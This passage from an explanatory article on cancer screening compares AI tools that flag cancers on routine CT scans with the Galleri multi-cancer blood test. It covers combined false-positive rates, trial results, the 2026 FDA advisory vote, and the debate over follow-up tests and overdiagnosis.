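The least specific program contributes the most to the combined false-positive rate. EAGLE's specificity was 99.2% in routine care, and PANDA and COCA each had a specificity of 99.8%. If their errors are independent, the three together would falsely flag 1.2% of healthy people whose scan covered all the organs. Adding GRAPE would raise this to 6.0% based on its specificity at the first regional hospital, or 14.9% based on its specificity at the second. A hospital might reasonably run the first three on every suitable scan and reserve GRAPE for people at high risk.

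False alerts are an even bigger problem for a general model. If RADAR raised a separate alert for each of its 146 conditions, with 99% specificity for each and independent errors, 77% of healthy people would get at least one false alert. Such a model makes more sense as an aid to a radiologist who is already reading the scan.

### Blood tests for many cancers

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company Grail, avoids some of this accumulation because it first gives one yes-or-no result for all cancers together. Tumors release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the pattern of chemical tags on these fragments, called methylation, differs between healthy and cancerous cells and between organs. The laboratory first decides whether there is a cancer signal, and only then predicts which organ it comes from. Vohnoutka reports in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite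 Doubts It Works* that the test covers more than 50 types of cancer.

The blood test requires a new sample, whereas EAGLE requires nothing new from the patient until it raises an alert. But anyone can have a blood test, including people who have never had a CT.

Researchers have tested the Galleri blood test in two large studies. Giridhar, McDonnell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Performance Results from Pathfinder 2*, reported on 35,878 Americans aged 50 or older with no suspicion of cancer. NHS-Galleri, a randomized trial with more than 142,000 people in England, compared people who had the blood test with people who had only the usual screening. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* gives the test's accuracy in the group that had it.

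| | Pathfinder 2 | NHS-Galleri |
|---|---|---|
| People with a positive result | 0.9% | 0.91% |
| Positive results that were correct | 60.3% | 52.0% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 39.3% | 30.7% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 99.55% |

Seven separate CT programs with independent errors would each need a specificity of 99.94% for their combined false alarm rate to match the 0.45% in the English trial. EAGLE reached that specificity at check-ups.

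The Galleri blood test misses most cancers, but its sensitivity can't be compared directly with EAGLE's 90%. The Galleri studies tested people who seemed well and counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed afterward, whereas tests of CT software include many patients whose doctors had already found the tumor.

Comparisons for a single cancer are also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues set their stomach cancer model to 99.5% specificity, matching a published blood test, and found a sensitivity of 69.4%, compared with 66.7% for the blood test. Cao and colleagues put the sensitivity of blood tests for early pancreatic cancer at about 50% to 60%, compared with more than 96% for PANDA. In both comparisons, the scan model and the blood tests were evaluated on different patients.

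After a positive blood test, the doctor also has to find the tumor. In Pathfinder 2, Galleri predicted the right origin in 91.3% of cases, and half of the patients with a positive result learned whether they had cancer within 48 days. Whole-body scans found cancer in seven of the 63 patients who had one after a first round of tests found nothing. Of all participants, 213 (0.6%) had an invasive procedure because of a positive result.

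The English trial, NHS-Galleri, did not meet its main goal, which was to reduce the combined number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV through yearly blood tests. That number did not differ between the groups. For 12 types of cancer that often go unnoticed until late, the trial reported 9% fewer stage IV diagnoses in the first round, 22% fewer in the second and 26% fewer in the third. There were more stage III cancers in the group that had the test. Finding some tumors at stage III instead of IV would explain both results, since it leaves the combined number unchanged.

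Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that such secondary findings are "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit". The trial has not yet reported whether the test reduces deaths.

The trial's cancer counts show why that question is hard to answer early. According to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*, screening of all kinds found 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the control group, a difference of 883. But the total number of cancers differed by only 237 (3,637 against 3,400). If the groups were the same size, doctors would have diagnosed about 646 of the extra cancers found by screening during the trial anyway. The other 237 may be cancers that would have been diagnosed later, or ones that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up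 should help to tell them apart, because the first kind will eventually appear in the control group.

In September 2026, an FDA advisory panel voted on Galleri. All ten members considered it safe, six considered it effective, and seven said its benefits outweighed its risks, with two against and one abstaining (Mogensen, *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*, 2026). The panel also wanted Grail to drop its claims of "early" detection (The Cancer Letter, *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval*, 2026). The FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, so approval would not mean that the test saves lives.

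The vote does not bind the FDA. GRAIL said in *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) that a decision was expected in the coming months. The company already sells the test in the United States without approval. Galleri has much stronger evidence than EAGLE does, including a randomized trial, but experts still disagree about whether it helps patients.

### The dispute over finding more

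Supporters of opportunistic screening point out that the patient has already had the scan. Makori told Gefen that radiologists who look for other diseases are "extracting the maximum potential from the test". Yankelevitz expects chest CT to bring "a revolution in the field of preventive health". Cao and colleagues describe the possibility of universal cancer detection with non-contrast CT.

They also argue that false alarms are affordable. If one in ten PANDA alerts is correct, doctors have to examine ten people to find one pancreatic cancer, which would cost between $1,264 and $1,685 in Shanghai. They report lower predictive values for established screening tests, at 4.4% for mammography and 3.8% for low-dose CT of the lungs. But those low values are easier to accept because randomized trials have shown that both tests reduce deaths from cancer, and there is no such evidence for PANDA.

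Critics worry about what follows an alert. Colin Pritchard, a cancer researcher at the University of Washington, told Mogensen that false positives from Galleri could lead people at low risk to have expensive scans or biopsies they did not need. The same concern applies to CT software. A follow-up scan may show a new unexplained spot that needs another test, and so on. If each test has a probability r of leading to another, an alert causes on average

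1 / (1 − r)

tests. With r at 20%, 1,000 false alerts lead to 1,250 tests, and with r at 50% they lead to 2,000. These probabilities are invented, and the real ones will depend on the organ. An endoscopy usually settles the question for the esophagus, but a small cyst in the pancreas may lead to years of repeat scans.

In the 16,420 hospital patients, PANDA found 26 lesions that doctors had missed at first. One was a ductal adenocarcinoma, one was a cancer that had spread from elsewhere, and a few others were tumors or growths that can become cancer. But 13 were cysts or cystic growths, most of which are benign, and six were cases of pancreatitis. The researchers invited 18 of the patients for an MRI during the COVID-19 pandemic, and only one came. Surgeons removed a 1.5-centimeter tumor from that patient. The software may have been very valuable to that patient, but several of the others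 learned about something that might never have harmed them.

The two sides also count false alerts differently. Cao and colleagues found that 80 of PANDA's 156 false positives were other diseases in or around the pancreas, and excluded them when calculating an adjusted specificity. Many of COCA's false positives were ulcerative colitis, Crohn's disease, diverticulitis or appendicitis. Supporters can reasonably call these useful discoveries, but a patient with appendicitis is usually in the hospital because of the pain, so the doctor learns little from the alert, and a colonoscopy to rule out cancer would be an extra burden. An unexpected finding is worth reporting if it leads to treatment the patient would not otherwise have had in time.

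A scan without alerts can also do harm if it reassures people too much. Vohnoutka reports that oncologists worry about this with Galleri, and using several CT programs together could also give the impression of a complete check. A man whose chest CT produced no alerts might skip his colonoscopy, although the scan showed almost none of his colon. Hospitals could reduce this risk by listing in the report which organs the software did and did not check.
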